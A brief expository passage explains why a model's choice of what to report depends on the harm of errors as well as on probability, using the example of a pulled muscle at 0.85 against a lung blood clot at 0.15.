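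The choice depends on harm as well as probability, because a mistake in one direction can do more harm than a mistake in the other. If a model gives a pulled muscle a probability of 0.85 and a blood clot in the lung 0.15, naming only the muscle would leave the patient's beliefs fairly close to the evidence, but the patient could die from an untreated clot.
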